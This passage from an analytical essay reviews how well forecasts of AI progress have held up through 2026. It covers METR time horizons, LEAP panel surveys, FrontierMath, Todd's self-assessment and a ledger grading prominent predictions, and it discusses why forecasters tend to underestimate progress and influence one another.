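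| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | 2026 |

The METR forecast was out of date almost immediately. LEAP's eighth wave included the same question, and the medians of all three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

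The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. LEAP's panel did better than the researchers but still expected to wait years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

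Todd identifies two mistakes that made his forecasts too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when on the usual curve for benchmark scores it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

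Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may even turn out too high. Overall, forecasters have underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but have judged its wider effects about correctly.

Bold forecasters do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks 11 prominent predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample,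 but much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The ledger marks a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd treats it as a small error. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, so Amodei's date was too early even for his own company, but much closer than a guess of the 2030s would have been. Musk's prediction was a worse miss, because nothing since has come as close to fulfilling it.

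### Why a good record may not carry over

Todd's results are a reason to trust the slowest groups less, but they don't show who is right about superintelligence. Nearly all the misses happened because the faster trend continued, so a forecaster who guessed that correctly would have done well on mathematics, coding and time horizons. Someone who always predicts very fast progress would also have looked skilful during these 18 months, but would have done badly in a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, and a dozen closely related questions do little to fix it.

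Earlier tests suggest that forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, though the test had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Cotra's 2020 forecast also underestimated progress, because methods improved faster than she assumed.

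This bias is hard to correct for. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they reached 94% about 13 months later, so progress was four to five times as fast as he expected. Dividing the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor would move their forecast from 2050 to about 2031, and dividing it by two would move it to 2038. Neither correction is well supported, because FrontierMath tests the kind of work at which AI improves fastest, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every desk job, including those where feedback is slow.

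When LEAP began, superforecasters usually predicted less AI progress than experts. By spring 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did, and expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028 instead of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' accuracy in a 2022 tournament, where 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

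A track record on technical questions may also be less useful from now on. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning, agents built on them, and about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the largest training run of 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Extending a straight line on a graph worked well for computing power and benchmark scores, but no such line exists for predicting whether governments will restrict AI. This matters less for forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down than for forecasts of what will actually happen.

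### Forecasters who influence one another

Several well-known people moved their dates earlier in the same month, November, but their forecasts are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Many of the forecasts rely on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind that estimate. If it is too high, many of the November forecasts are too early for the same reason. Forecasters also read one another's posts, appear on one another's podcasts and use one another's models.

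Opinion has swung like this before. By the time Wiblin published a video explaining why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025, new coding agents had changed the mood again. He thinks the mood about AI has risen and fallen since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which he trusts more than any other single measure, shows no slump to match the pessimism of autumn 2025.

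Surveys that collect answers privately from hundreds of people are less exposed to this, but they are slow to reflect new evidence and include many people who don't follow it closely. LEAP's panel answered its AGI question before the November reports, so those answers are a useful baseline. If the institute asks the question again, the change among experts who don't work on AI timelines would show how persuasive the new evidence is outside the small group that publishes most of the forecasts.
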